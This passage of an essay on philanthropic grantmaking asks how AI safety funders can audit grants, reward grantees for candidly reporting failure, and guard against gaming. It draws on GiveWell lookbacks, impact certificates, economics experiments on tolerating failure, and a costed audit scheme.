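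If one grant was worth more than the whole programme cost, the programme paid off even if every other grant achieved nothing, provided none of them did serious harm. But this argument also assumes that $7.6 million is a fair measure of value, and that figure depends on what another funder was willing to pay. If Coefficient Giving overrates Timaeus, Manifund's estimate will be too high as well. Groups that are good at gaming are often good at raising money, so a funder that counts later funding as success may be misled by the same group both when it makes a grant and when it judges the results.

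A success is also weak evidence that whoever picked the project was skilled, because a funder that backs enough risky projects, like Larkfield with its ten long shots, will probably have at least one success.

Critics can select examples too. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave a studio $100,000 for a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic found no trace of the game and cited the grant to question the fund's judgement. The fund manager who evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said that most early-stage projects of this kind fail. Neither the game nor Timaeus shows how a typical grant turned out.

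A random sample would show that, but it would be a poor way to measure the total benefit. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants and one of them produces nearly all the value. An auditor who draws ten at random has a 90% chance of missing it and concluding that the programme was nearly worthless. If the sample includes it, the auditor will overestimate the total about tenfold.

It would be better to combine the two methods. The auditor could check whether each of the funder's claimed successes was real and whether the grant made a difference, and draw a random sample from the remaining grants to estimate how often they failed or did harm. If a sample of twenty included no harmful grants, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 14%.

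### GiveWell's lookbacks

In 2025, GiveWell began formally reviewing its past grants in what it calls lookbacks. Each one compares what GiveWell expected when it made the grant with what it now thinks happened. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers the first two in the table, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* adds three more.

| Grant | What GiveWell found |
|---|---|
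| $17 million for cash incentives to vaccinate children in Nigeria | 7,900 deaths averted, against 4,300 projected |
| $7.5 million for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria | 450 deaths averted by the $5.5 million spent in the first two years, against 2,200 projected |
| About $65 million for chlorine dispensers in Africa | About a third as many users as estimated |
| Mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About as cost-effective as estimated |
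| $13 million for advice to Tanzania's government on treating pneumonia | Clinics stocking the right drug rose from 48% to 90%, but the government was already working towards this |

GiveWell chose the first two grants to look back at not at random, but because they were large or otherwise important, enough time had passed, and the results could inform its next decisions. These reasons did not depend on how well the grants had gone, so the selection could include a grant with a bad result, as it did.

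The review of the chlorine dispensers shows why a funder needs data from someone other than the grantee. The charity that ran the dispensers had monitored their use itself, and a separate study in Kenya then suggested that far fewer people were using them than the charity had reported. GiveWell and the charity commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, and GiveWell decided not to renew the funding. GiveWell attributes the difference in usage figures to several causes and does not accuse the charity of gaming.

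GiveWell was reviewing its own decisions, and it made mistakes. Twelve days after publishing the first lookbacks, it found an error that had lowered its estimate of the deaths averted by all its vaccination funding to about 27,000, when the figure should have been 45,000. It could find and explain the error because it had published the calculation.

The Tanzanian review comes closest to an AI safety funder's situation, because GiveWell could not observe what the government would have done without advice. GiveWell instead compared the pneumonia drug with medicines the advisers had not worked on, and found that clinics had started stocking those medicines more slowly. Larkfield's funder could similarly compare the reporting duty with other clauses in the same bill. If the clauses Larkfield did not work on advanced just as fast, its help probably mattered less than it claims. The comparison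 would be rough, since groups may choose to work on the clauses most likely to pass.

### Speculation grants

A review that comes after the money is spent affects a grantee only if something still depends on it. Some funders therefore attach a reward to the later judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with the people who choose its fast grants:

1. The fund gives a budget to each of a group of volunteers, called speculation grantors.
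2. An organisation that can't wait for the next regular round applies, and a grantor can fund it straight away.
3. The recommenders in a later round value the project through the S-process.
4. The fund adds to the budgets of grantors whose choices the recommenders valued highly. It calls the contracts behind these adjustments "impact futures".

When Survival and Flourishing Fund staff announced the programme on a public forum, about 20 grantors had a combined budget of roughly $10 million, up from $4 million at the start.

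Suppose the fund divides $1 million of extra budget among grantors in proportion to the value that the recommenders see in their speculation grants. If one grantor's early gift to Larkfield accounts for a tenth of the total value, that grantor gets another $100,000 to give away. Grantors who keep backing projects that disappoint the recommenders lose influence over time.

If the recommenders will consider more than Larkfield's 80 meetings, the grantor has a reason to do so too. But a regular round may follow only a few months after the speculation grant, when there is little new evidence. In that case, the scheme rewards grantors who can predict the recommenders' tastes. Manifund has a looser version that gives larger budgets to regrantors who make exciting grants.

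### Impact certificates and retroactive rounds

An impact certificate is a claim to the credit for a piece of work, which its holder can sell. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014 and tried it on a small scale the following year with Katja Grace, another researcher. For Larkfield it could work like this:

1. Larkfield needs $100,000 to draft clauses for the bill, and an investor pays that sum for the certificate.
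2. Larkfield does the work.
3. Two years later, a funder examines the bill and decides what the clauses were worth.
4. If the funder buys the certificate for $300,000, the investor triples the money. If the clauses went nowhere, the investor loses it all.

The investor will take part only if the chance of success seems above one in three, and so has good reason to ask the committee lawyers whether they want Larkfield's help. Larkfield gets paid at the start, which matters to a group with eight salaries to cover. But once it has sold the whole certificate, it earns nothing more by doing the work well. It could keep a fifth of the certificate to restore some incentive, but it would then share the investor's existing reason to exaggerate the results to the final buyer.

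The blog Astral Codex Ten planned a market of this kind for projects its grants programme had turned down, according to the archive page *Long-Term Future Fund*. Anyone could buy shares in a project, with any profits going to charity, and the Long-Term Future Fund was one of five possible buyers at the end.

Retroactive funding can also work without investors. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network built on Ethereum, has held several rounds since 2021 on the theory that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Developers do the work at their own expense, then apply with an account of what it achieved. Selected voters decide how to divide a pot of Optimism's tokens.

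In Optimism's third funding round, voted on in late 2023, 501 projects shared 30 million tokens. The median vote set each project's payment, but a project also needed votes from at least 17 people. That gave applicants a reason to campaign among voters, who had more than 600 applications to consider. In the next round, voters chose which measures of use should count, rather than scoring each project. Bots can inflate such measures, so some counted only users the network had reason to trust. Optimism changed several rules at once and had no comparison group, so its rounds can't show how much gaming any one rule prevented.

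### Gambles that nobody pays for

A funder that pays for good outcomes and ignores bad ones encourages people to gamble. Suppose Larkfield could run a campaign of personal attacks on AI executives. The campaign has a 10% chance of getting a strong law passed, which the funder values at $10 million, and a 90% chance of turning lawmakers against AI regulation for years, a harm of $20 million. Larkfield could instead keep drafting, with a 60% chance of a benefit worth $800,000 and no risk of harm. Each option costs an investor $50,000, and the funder later pays ten cents per dollar of benefit.

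| | Attack campaign | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to the funder | −$17 million | $480,000 |
| Investor's expected income | $100,000 | $48,000 |
| Investor's expected profit | $50,000 | −$2,000 |

The investor will back the campaign and turn down the drafting. A commenter on the speculation grants announcement raised the same objection. If the fund never values a project below zero, a grantor who wants a bigger budget may back a project with a 10% chance of great success even if it is harmful on average. The temptation grows if all the other grantors refuse, because the one who funds the project will then collect most of the reward.

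A harmful project needs only one speculation grantor to fund it. This could happen by mistake even though the grantors are volunteers who gain only the power to give more money away, and most of them presumably care whether a project does harm. If each of 20 grantors independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The fund could let other grantors object before the money goes out, though this would slow down funding.

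Another remedy is to require a deposit that the investor loses if the campaign backfires. A deposit of about $56,000 would remove the expected profit because the harm is so likely. Suppose instead that the campaign had a 10% chance of the same success, an 89% chance of doing nothing and a 1% chance of a $200 million disaster. Its expected value would still be negative, at −$1 million, but the deposit would have to exceed $5 million, which few investors could afford. If the disaster left nobody alive to collect the deposit, a deposit of any size would be useless.

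The funder would also have to notice the harm, which is harder than noticing that a law passed. If lawmakers never propose a law because a campaign annoyed them, there is little evidence of the damage. People in the field call this "poisoning the well", and they often disagree about how likely it is. Sempere considered the risk for a group that lobbied the British parliament on behalf of future generations, and thought it low.

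The funder could instead pay for what a careful outsider would have expected when the work began. The attack campaign would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, so investors would have no reason to back it. Somebody would have to write down the risks before the work started, because success makes them look smaller in hindsight. Paying afterwards was appealing partly because nobody would need to forecast, and this approach loses that advantage.

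### Courting the later judges

Paying afterwards also gives people more time to influence the judges. Suppose five known judges will set the price of Larkfield's certificate, probably at about $300,000. If spending $4,000 on each judge's travel and dinners would raise that price by 10%, the investor would spend $20,000 and gain $30,000.

The funder could draw the five judges at random from a pool of 50 once the work is finished. Larkfield would then have to spend $200,000 courting the whole pool for the same gain, and if it courted only five people, it would reach an average of 0.5 judges. But AI safety is a small field, and Larkfield's staff may meet most of the 50 at conferences anyway, so winning them over could cost almost nothing.

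Grantors and investors can also choose projects to suit the judges' preferences without meeting them. A speculation grantor who knows which research agendas the recommenders admire can fund those and gain budget when the recommenders approve. The grants may then look better in every round only because the grantors are copying the recommenders. To detect this, the fund could ask people outside the process to score a few of the same projects and compare their scores with the recommenders'.

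Applicants try to charm ordinary funders too, and a judge who assesses the work afterwards at least has more evidence. When Larkfield first applied, it could offer only a promise to draft clauses. Two years later, a judge can read the bill and call the committee lawyers, so charm matters less. The advantage is much smaller for a theoretical research agenda that may take ten years to prove useful, because after two years the judge still has to rely mostly on other researchers' opinions of it.

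## Rewarding honest reports of failure

A funder looking back at a grant would learn more, and sooner, if the grantee said what had gone wrong. Larkfield's staff know which draft the committee lawyers threw away and which meetings wasted everyone's time. But they have a reason to keep quiet, because the funder also decides whether to renew the grant. A funder can try to change this by promising that grantees who report failures will still have a good chance of renewal.

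### When honesty pays

Suppose the committee publishes its bill without the reporting duty, and Larkfield knows that its own work was partly to blame. If it says so, the funder renews the grant with chance *c*. Larkfield could instead fill its annual report with the eight fellows who found government jobs. If the funder doesn't find out, it renews with chance *h*. It finds out with chance *q*, and it never renews a group that it has caught hiding a failure. Honesty pays when

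*c* ≥ (1 − *q*)*h*

Suppose *h* is 0.8. If the funder uncovers one hidden failure in ten, it has to renew at least 72% of the groups that confess. If it uncovers half, 40% is enough. Auditing therefore lets the funder reward honesty while renewing fewer failed projects. If the funder renewed 50% of the groups that confess, honesty would cost Larkfield an expected $330,000 on its $1.5 million grant if *q* were 0.1, but would gain it an expected $150,000 if *q* were 0.5.

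The funder has to be strict about concealment as well as lenient about failure. If it renewed 40% of the groups it caught hiding something, the required *c* at *q* = 0.5 would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. It also shouldn't renew failed projects more readily than successful ones, or some groups will have an incentive to fail.

A grantee's other funders can remove its incentive to report a failure. Suppose the main funder uncovers one hidden failure in ten and renews 76% of the groups that report their own, which makes honesty worth $60,000 to Larkfield. If news of the report lowers Larkfield's chance of a $500,000 grant from another funder by 20 percentage points, it loses $100,000 in expected funding and would do better to say nothing. A promise from one funder may therefore work only if the report stays confidential or the other funders make the same promise.

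The inequality applies only if Larkfield knows it has failed. If the group has come to believe that its 80 meetings were the goal, it won't see any failure to report, however generous the terms for reporting one.

### A promise the funder will want to break

When a grant comes up for renewal, the funder has already read the grantee's report of failure and would often rather fund a group that succeeded. This may be reasonable. Suppose half of all policy groups are strong and succeed in 60% of their projects, while the others succeed in 30%. A group that has just succeeded has a 67% chance of being strong, and its next project has a 50% chance of success. For a group that has just failed, those chances are 36% and 41%. If the funder breaks its promise to Larkfield and funds a group that succeeded, it raises this year's chance of a successful project by nine percentage points. But its grantees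 will notice, and the following year none of them will report a failure.

A funder that expects to close soon, or whose programme officers change jobs often, has little reason to worry about how next year's applicants will respond if it breaks its promises. It could bind itself by writing the renewal terms into the grant agreement, or by setting aside money that only groups with a reported failure can receive. It could also publish how many groups reported a failure and how many of those it renewed. Applicants would then have reason to distrust a funder that promised to renew 72% of these groups but renewed only 40%.

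At least one foundation has kept such a promise. *Grant Makers Open Up About Failed Projects in Hopes Others Can Learn* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2013) describes how the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation gave arts groups $3.2 million for experiments and told them it would not penalise failure. Streb, a dance company in Brooklyn, spent $25,000 on a project to attract teenagers, which failed. It reported the mixed results online, and the foundation gave it another $25,000. The Robin Hood Foundation, which funds anti-poverty work in New York, offers less protection. A charity that misses its targets after a year gets help and another year to improve, but loses its funding if it still falls short by the third year.

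Programme officers may not be free to make promises, because they have superiors too. James Canales, who ran the James Irvine Foundation, told the Chronicle that trustees fear outsiders will think a foundation wastes money if it declares a failure. Joel Fleishman, who has written a book on foundations, says staff therefore often gloss over failures when they report to their boards. An officer who passes on Larkfield's report of failure also admits to having recommended the grant.

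### Bad luck, bad work and wrong theories

Whether a failed group deserves more money depends on why it failed.

| What went wrong at Larkfield | Kind of failure | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| An early election kills the bill two weeks before the vote | A good bet that lost | Renew about as readily as before |
| Larkfield sends its draft a month after the committee's deadline | Poor execution | Renew only if Larkfield has fixed the cause |
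| The bill becomes law, but companies report only trivial incidents | A theory shown to be wrong | Stop this work, and consider paying the same staff to try something else |

The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder, has long sorted its failures in roughly this way. In about 2003, its president at the time, Paul Brest, said that staff reviewed their least successful grants each quarter and asked where the failure arose (Hartnell, *Paul Brest Interview*). Sometimes staff had not checked the applicant properly, or the theory of change was weak. In other cases nobody had done anything wrong, because a funder that takes risks will have failures. Brest had also begun to notice that projects often faltered when their leaders left.

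Larkfield will want to call every failure bad luck. If the funder renews 80% of unlucky groups and 40% of careless ones, a careless group gains by blaming the election unless the funder detects at least half of such false excuses. Dated emails help the funder check, as does a probability the group stated in advance. A group that gave the clause a 25% chance can more plausibly blame bad luck than one that gave it 90%, though a single result proves little either way.

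Reports that a theory was wrong are probably the most useful to other people. If five groups are each about to spend $300,000 on the assumption that companies will report serious incidents, one candid report from Larkfield could save them most of the combined $1.5 million. They would learn much less from a report of a missed deadline. But a wrong theory is the hardest failure to admit for a group whose staff have built their careers on it.

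### Experiments on tolerating failure

Economists have studied the related problem of how to get people to try new things when they may lose their pay or job if the attempt fails.

Suppose a grantee's usual method succeeds half the time. A new method is equally likely to be one that works 90% of the time or one that never works, so its first trial has a 45% chance of success. A grantee that sticks to the usual method for two years can expect one success. If it tries the new method first and goes back to the old one only after a failure, it can expect 1.13 successes, so the funder should want it to experiment. But if the grantee needs a success in the first year to get renewed, it will choose the usual method, because 50% is better than 45%.

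*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out the cheapest contract that gets a worker to experiment in a two-year model like this. The employer rewards success only in the second year. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, an early failure can be better evidence that the worker tried it than two successes would be, and the employer may even have to pay for the failure. On its own, such a payment would attract people who did no work, so the contract also needs a large reward for lasting success. That reward also discourages deliberate failure, because a worker who spoils the first year's results gives up the chance to earn it.

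In Manso's model, an employer who can't commit beyond one-year contracts also has to pay more to get the worker to experiment, and sometimes can't do it at any price. This is because paying for success in the first year favours the old method, while paying for failure favours idleness. One-year contracts work just as well as a long one for getting the worker to repeat a familiar task.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea with 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The best location was the school, but a stand there needed a very different recipe and price, so people who moved usually lost money at first.

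| How participants earned money | Share at the best location in the end |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ended after round 10 if early profits were too low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment of $2.50 if the game ended early | 65% |

People on the fixed wage were free to experiment but did so less carefully. Only 55% kept proper notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who would earn from the last ten rounds. The threat of an early end undid most of the benefit of tolerance, and a small payment restored about half of that loss. The threat's effect depends on its details, since participants could clear the profit threshold by staying in the business district.

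The best-known field evidence comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with two groups, 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 scientists with an unusually long and generous kind of government grant. The institute then funded scientists for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and phased out its support if it did not renew. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research, lasted three to five years, had more specific aims and stopped at once if not renewed, according to *Big ideas* (2009), a news report on the research.

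After adjusting for earlier records, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners and 96% more papers that ended up in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. But the institute also gave them more money and freedom, and it had picked them because it expected them to do exceptional work. Azoulay and colleagues could adjust for past publications, but not for everything the selection panel saw, and they could not separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of the extra money and freedom.

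None of this research tested whether people tell the truth, because the outcomes could be seen without relying on their reports. In the model, employer and worker both see whether the project succeeded. In the lemonade stand experiment, the computer recorded the profits, and anyone can look up a scientist's citations. The results are good evidence that tolerance leads people to attempt harder things, and an AI safety funder might want it for that reason alone. Tolerance also raises *c*, so it is reasonable to guess that it makes grantees' reports more honest, but the research doesn't show this.

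The $2.50 payment suggests a way to reward candour without renewing a failed project. The funder could offer a closing grant to groups that report a failure and don't get renewed. If it renews 40% of the groups that report a failure and uncovers one hidden failure in ten, the closing grant has to be $800,000 to make honesty worthwhile for Larkfield, which is more than most funders would pay. If it uncovers four in ten, the grant only has to be $200,000, enough to pay eight people for a month or two while they write up what they learned and look for work.

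### Confessing to something small

Grantees can also game a reward for candour by reporting only the failures that do them little harm. Larkfield could report disappointing attendance at a spring workshop but not mention that the committee lawyers have stopped returning its calls. It could also describe a fellowship that went badly four years ago, under a director who has since left, and say that the experience improved the organisation.

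Foundations themselves sometimes admit a smaller failure in place of a larger one. In *Philanthropy's Preoccupation With Airing Failures Is a Mixed Blessing* (2017), the historian Benjamin Soskis compared some public apologies to pleading guilty to a lesser charge. One of his examples is the Gates Foundation, which had promoted national standards for American schools. Its chief executive regretted underestimating the resources that schools would need and failing to involve teachers early enough. Soskis points out that she was admitting a mistake in how the foundation had sold the programme, not in the programme itself.

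A quota for failures has the same problem. Hartnell had heard that the Ford Foundation would think it was taking too few risks if fewer than 17% of its grants failed. Staff who were short of failures at the end of the year could relabel a few mediocre grants as failures.

Grantees gain less from admitting small failures if the funder chooses which failures they discuss. The funder could ask Larkfield about the missed target that used the most money, the step in its plan that now looks least likely, or what it has stopped doing as a result. A group can easily describe a lesson it doesn't believe, but it would give up a lot by closing a programme or returning $100,000 because of that lesson.

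### Worst-grant contests and failure reports

The Hewlett Foundation's quarterly reviews grew into an internal contest in which each department named a grant that had disappointed it and explained why. Programme officers were reluctant at first but came to embrace it, according to Bridgespan's *The Worst Grant Contest* (2013). A later account by the foundation's grants management team describes an annual all-staff discussion of failures, so the practice lasted in some form for at least a decade. Nobody seems to have measured whether it improved the foundation's later grants.

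The grants team brought a modest failure to that discussion. It had tried to clear up confusion about when grantees' reports were due, but it met strong opinions on both sides and left the dates unchanged. The team drew sensible lessons about making decisions without a consensus. But people invited to discuss any failure they like can just as easily choose a small one like this as a wasted $20 million.

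Hewlett has also disclosed a larger failure, in an 81-page report on a programme to reduce poverty in three neighbourhoods near San Francisco. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Learning from Foundations’ Mistakes* puts the programme's cost at $20 million and notes that Brest's cover letter called it a "great disappointment". Brest said of such disclosures that "the only thing at stake is our egos", as quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Make New Efforts to Discuss Failures*. That is true of a foundation with its own endowment, but Larkfield has eight salaries at stake, so a practice that suits Hewlett's staff may not suit the groups they fund.

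Few foundations followed this example. In *Foundations Fail at Failing*, Remaley searched the websites of 21 foundations that supported research on effective philanthropy, using words such as "mistake" and "lessons learned". Most had a few scattered evaluations, many of them flattering, and only a handful discussed their own failures in any detail.

Engineers Without Borders Canada, a development charity, is a closer comparison because it depends on donors. In 2008 it began publishing an annual failure report, with signed accounts by staff and volunteers of their mistakes. The reports attracted a lot of attention and some imitators, and seem to have stopped after about a decade. The charity's survival suggests that donors will tolerate such candour, at least from a group that becomes known for it, but doesn't show that they would tolerate it from the next charity to try.

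### Pilots and the World Bank

American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence since 1976. The aviation regulator had tried to collect such reports the year before, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could take away their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the job. It removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. In return for pilots' reports, the regulator waives fines and suspensions for most unintentional violations they report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

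The waiver matters only if the regulator learns of the violation another way, so pilots who think somebody noticed have the most reason to file. In the inequality, a higher *q* makes the offer more attractive. The scheme has collected more than two million reports. Nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because there is no comparable group of pilots without it, and the number of reports on a hazard depends on who chooses to file.

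An AI safety version could have a third party collect reports of failures from many grantees and publish them without names. Removing the names would give little anonymity, since everyone in the field could guess which eight-person group had failed to get a reporting duty through committee. The reports could help other groups avoid the same mistakes, but the funder would learn nothing about Larkfield in particular, so it couldn't use them to decide which grants to renew.

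The World Bank uses self-reports to judge its projects. When a project ends, staff rate its outcome on a six-point scale, and an evaluation group that answers to the Bank's board reviews the rating. Over the decades the system has been in use, the evaluators have lowered ratings considerably more often than they have raised them. The difference gives a rough measure of how much staff overrate their work. It may understate the problem, because the evaluators usually work from the staff's own report and visit only a minority of projects.

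Funders might also do better to reward a small gap between a grantee's own rating and an outsider's than to reward confession. Larkfield could rate itself from 1 to 6 on each of its main targets, and an outsider could rate two of them again. A group that gave itself a 2 and got a 2 from the outsider would have shown candour, and so would one that gave itself a 5 and got a 5. But the Bank's evaluators reported in 2016 that the attention to ratings made staff less candid and left them little room to learn from their projects.

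### Negative results in AI safety research

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders. These tools try to split the activity inside a language model into separate pieces, each matching a concept people can recognise. In March 2025, the team published a prominent admission that it was disappointed with them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether the tools helped detect users with harmful intentions, including ones who disguised their requests with tricks the detector had not seen in training.

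Classifiers that used about 20 of the autoencoder's features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, while a linear probe, a much simpler classifier that needs much less compute, was nearly perfect. Training the autoencoder on more suitable data closed only about half the gap. Partly because other researchers had found similar problems, the team moved away from basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It did not call them useless, and had used them to find flaws in its own test data.

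Smith and colleagues worked for a company and could move to other projects, so they did not have to ask a funder to renew a grant for the method they had just criticised. The forum that published their post displayed it more prominently, partly because it reported negative results. They had also changed their own plans, which makes it hard to dismiss their admission as insincere.

Experts still disagreed about what had failed. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the simple probe at this task. On that view, the result was weaker evidence against the tool than against hopes for interpretability in general. One of the researchers replied that the test was only one of several reasons for changing direction. A funder reading a report like this would have trouble deciding which theory had turned out wrong,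 even if everyone were completely honest.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar verdict, and one of the main machine learning conferences accepted the paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being repeatedly misled by promising early results, until they compared the tools with a strong alternative and the advantage disappeared. They had hoped the tools would do better, and if a grant report had been due halfway through, they could have written a very positive one in good faith.

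*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which the same conference accepted in 2026, refers to a growing number of negative results and adds more. In an artificial test where the right answers were known, three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features. Researchers can therefore build a reputation on negative results, at least about a method that many others use. A negative result about one's own little-known idea is probably harder to publish, but it is the kind a funder most needs from a small grantee.

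### What AI safety groups admit, and when

Groups that depend on grants have mostly been frank about their failures after the money ran out. In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe appealed for donations to keep the Center for AI Policy open, and wrote that it had been doing its work well. That September, the post-mortem *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* listed hiring mistakes and funders' high bar for advocacy among the causes of the closure. The two accounts are compatible, since a group can do good work and still hire badly, but the second appeared when the center no longer had a grant to lose.

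The founder of a start-up for automating safety research published an even blunter account after winding it down in 2026. He wrote that he had tried to do too much, built tools for himself and shown them to hardly anyone. Coefficient Giving had already turned down his request for $1 million, citing a lack of research experience, so the account can't have influenced that decision. He also regretted not making up estimates of how much his work would reduce the risk from AI, because he thought funders wanted them. Applicants who read his honest account could therefore learn to invent such estimates.

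Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety, closed in 2025 for lack of funding but did not describe its work as a failure. It had held calls with 311 people, and 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had sped up their involvement. Only 52% gave feedback, so about 41% of everyone Arkose called reported this benefit. Funders had told Arkose little or nothing about why they turned it down, so if they saw a flaw in its approach, Arkose could not learn from it or report it.

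Some admissions concern the whole field. In the first part of *Have we already lost?*, an essay from April 2026, the author looks back at the AI safety community's plans from two years earlier and concedes having been naive. The second part says that none of several research agendas has had massive success. This is useful to a funder choosing between agendas, but it doesn't put any particular group's grant at risk, because the whole field shares the failure.

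An admission of failure is a better test of candour when it is made while asking for money. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), which researches how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, made one in an annual review that was also a fundraising appeal. It said that staff departures had significantly affected its community building and that it had given the broader activities lower priority. This was fairly safe to admit, because it concerned one programme and the departures explained it. But donors read it before deciding whether to give, which was not true of the post-mortems.

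## Which defences conflict and what a combined scheme costs

A funder that is lenient about reported failures still needs a way to catch groups that hide them, so it will probably want more than one of the five defences, but some of them work badly together.

### Agreed targets and hidden criteria

If Larkfield and its funder sign a plan with four predictions, Larkfield will expect to be judged on those four. If the funder then refuses to renew the grant because of something outside the plan, its other grantees will hear about it, treat next year's plan as paperwork and go back to guessing what the funder wants.

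The funder can agree the targets openly and still hide what it will check, by drawing lots to decide which grantees to audit and which of their claims to test. Larkfield would know what it has to achieve but not which of its claims the funder will check.

### Rotation and comparison over time

New judges make this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. Agreed predictions partly solve this, because outcomes such as whether a committee adopted a clause by month 12 don't depend on who is judging. The funder could replace its whole panel and still see how often grantees hit the targets they had called 60% likely.

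### Audits and confessions

Audits encourage candour if being caught is worse for a grantee than confessing, so they don't help if a confession also ends the grant. Larkfield would then lose its grant by confessing but keep some chance of renewal by staying quiet, however many grantees the funder audited.

If Larkfield can wait for the audit lottery and confess only if it is picked, it has no reason to report a failure earlier. The funder should set a deadline for reporting failures and hold the lottery the day after.

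Audits can also make a check measure unreliable. If the same committee lawyers answer the auditor's questions and the funder's unrewarded survey, Larkfield has a reason to court them. The funder should therefore survey different people.

### A scheme for twenty grants

Suppose one of Larkfield's smaller funders makes twenty one-year grants of $500,000, or $10 million in all. That is about one person's workload at the field's largest funder. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advertisement, puts the average at more than $10 million a year for each grantmaker on its catastrophic-risk team. The scheme could work like this:

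1. Before the money goes out, each grantee agrees four predictions with the funder, each with an observable sign, a deadline and a probability.
2. Once a year, a contractor asks two outsiders per grant whose work they have used. The funder looks at the answers only for the portfolio as a whole and keeps them out of renewal decisions.
3. At the end of the year, each grantee reports what happened, including its failures.
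4. The next day, the funder draws four grantees by lot. An outside auditor tests five random claims from each, and a second auditor repeats part of one audit.
5. The funder renews at least three-quarters of the groups that reported a failure and none that it caught hiding one.

The second step has a partial precedent. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, some grantees have to file short reports for legal reasons. The team does not use these in its renewal decisions, so it can keep them as simple as possible.

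The three-quarters in the last step comes from the candour inequality. The auditors visit 20% of grantees and, on the earlier assumption, notice half of the hidden failures at those they visit, so a group that hides a failure has a 10% chance of exposure. If that group would have an 80% chance of renewal when not exposed, a group that confesses needs at least a 72% chance.

### What the scheme costs

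Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* offers an associate programme officer $254,000 a year. Adding a quarter for insurance and office costs and dividing by 220 working days puts the funder's staff time at about $1,440 a day. Grantees' time could be priced at $2,000 a day, based on Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, which says some teams could offer rejected applicants up to $250 an hour for time spent on a long investigation. Outside auditors and contractors might charge $1,000 a day. The number of days each task takes is a guess.

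| Task | Assumption | Funder days | Outside days | Grantee days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree predictions | One day for each side per grant | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Report and score results | Half a day for the funder and one for the grantee, per grant | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Check measure | 40 calls, at four a day | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Four audits | One day for the funder, eight for the auditor and three for the grantee, per audit | 4 | 32 | 12 |
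| One back-check | Three days | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Run the lottery and apply the renewal rule | Six days a year | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 45 | 52 |

The funder would spend about $103,000 and the grantees $104,000, together 2.1% of the portfolio. If a grantee's day costs $800, as at Larkfield, the total falls to $144,000.

The funder's own share, about 1% of its grants, is not unusual. *The Value of our Evaluations* (Arbreton, Trivedi and Twersky, 2018) found that the Hewlett Foundation's spending on evaluation rose from 0.7% of its grants in 2013 to 1.3% in 2016, and recommended 1.5% to 2%. In a 2016 report, the Center for Effective Philanthropy put foundations' median spending on evaluation at $200,000 a year, but only 35% of respondents were quite or extremely confident of their figure.

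This scheme would take more of grantees' time than usual. *Before and After 2020* (Malmgren, 2024) compared surveys of the grantees of 61 American funders before and during the pandemic. The median time they spent on monitoring, reporting and evaluation for one funder fell from eight hours a year to six. This scheme would take 16 hours for most groups and 40 for the four that get an audit. The funder could add about $5,200 to each grant to cover the average cost. In a survey reported in Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Learning and Evaluation* (2025), 38% of the funders that require grantees to conduct evaluations gave them no extra money to do so.

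The estimate depends heavily on how long it takes to agree on the predictions, which was also the main uncertainty in the dispute over half a day of reporting. If each side spends one more day per grant, the total rises by $69,000, slightly more than the combined cost of the four audits and the back-check. The audits are cheap because they only test whether reports are true. Hewlett's median evaluation contract in 2016 was $137,000, but those contracts mostly judged something much broader than one grantee's report. Four contracts at that price would cost 5.5% of the portfolio.

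The renewal rule has a cost that would not appear in a budget. Suppose eight groups report a failure, and the rule requires the funder to renew six of them instead of three. In the earlier example of strong and weak groups, a group that has just failed has a 41% chance of success next time, compared with 45% for an untested newcomer. Each extra renewal therefore loses about 9% of the value of a $500,000 grant, or about $136,000 across all three.

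The combined scheme costs about $343,000, or 3.4% of the portfolio. Nobody has measured how much AI safety money gaming wastes, but if it wastes a tenth, the scheme has to prevent about a third of that waste to pay for itself. The promise of an audit reduced missing money in Indonesian villages by about 30%, and a similar reduction here would fall slightly short. If gaming wastes only 3%, preventing all of it wouldn't cover the scheme's cost, though what the funder learns might still improve its next grants.

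### When the grant is $50,000

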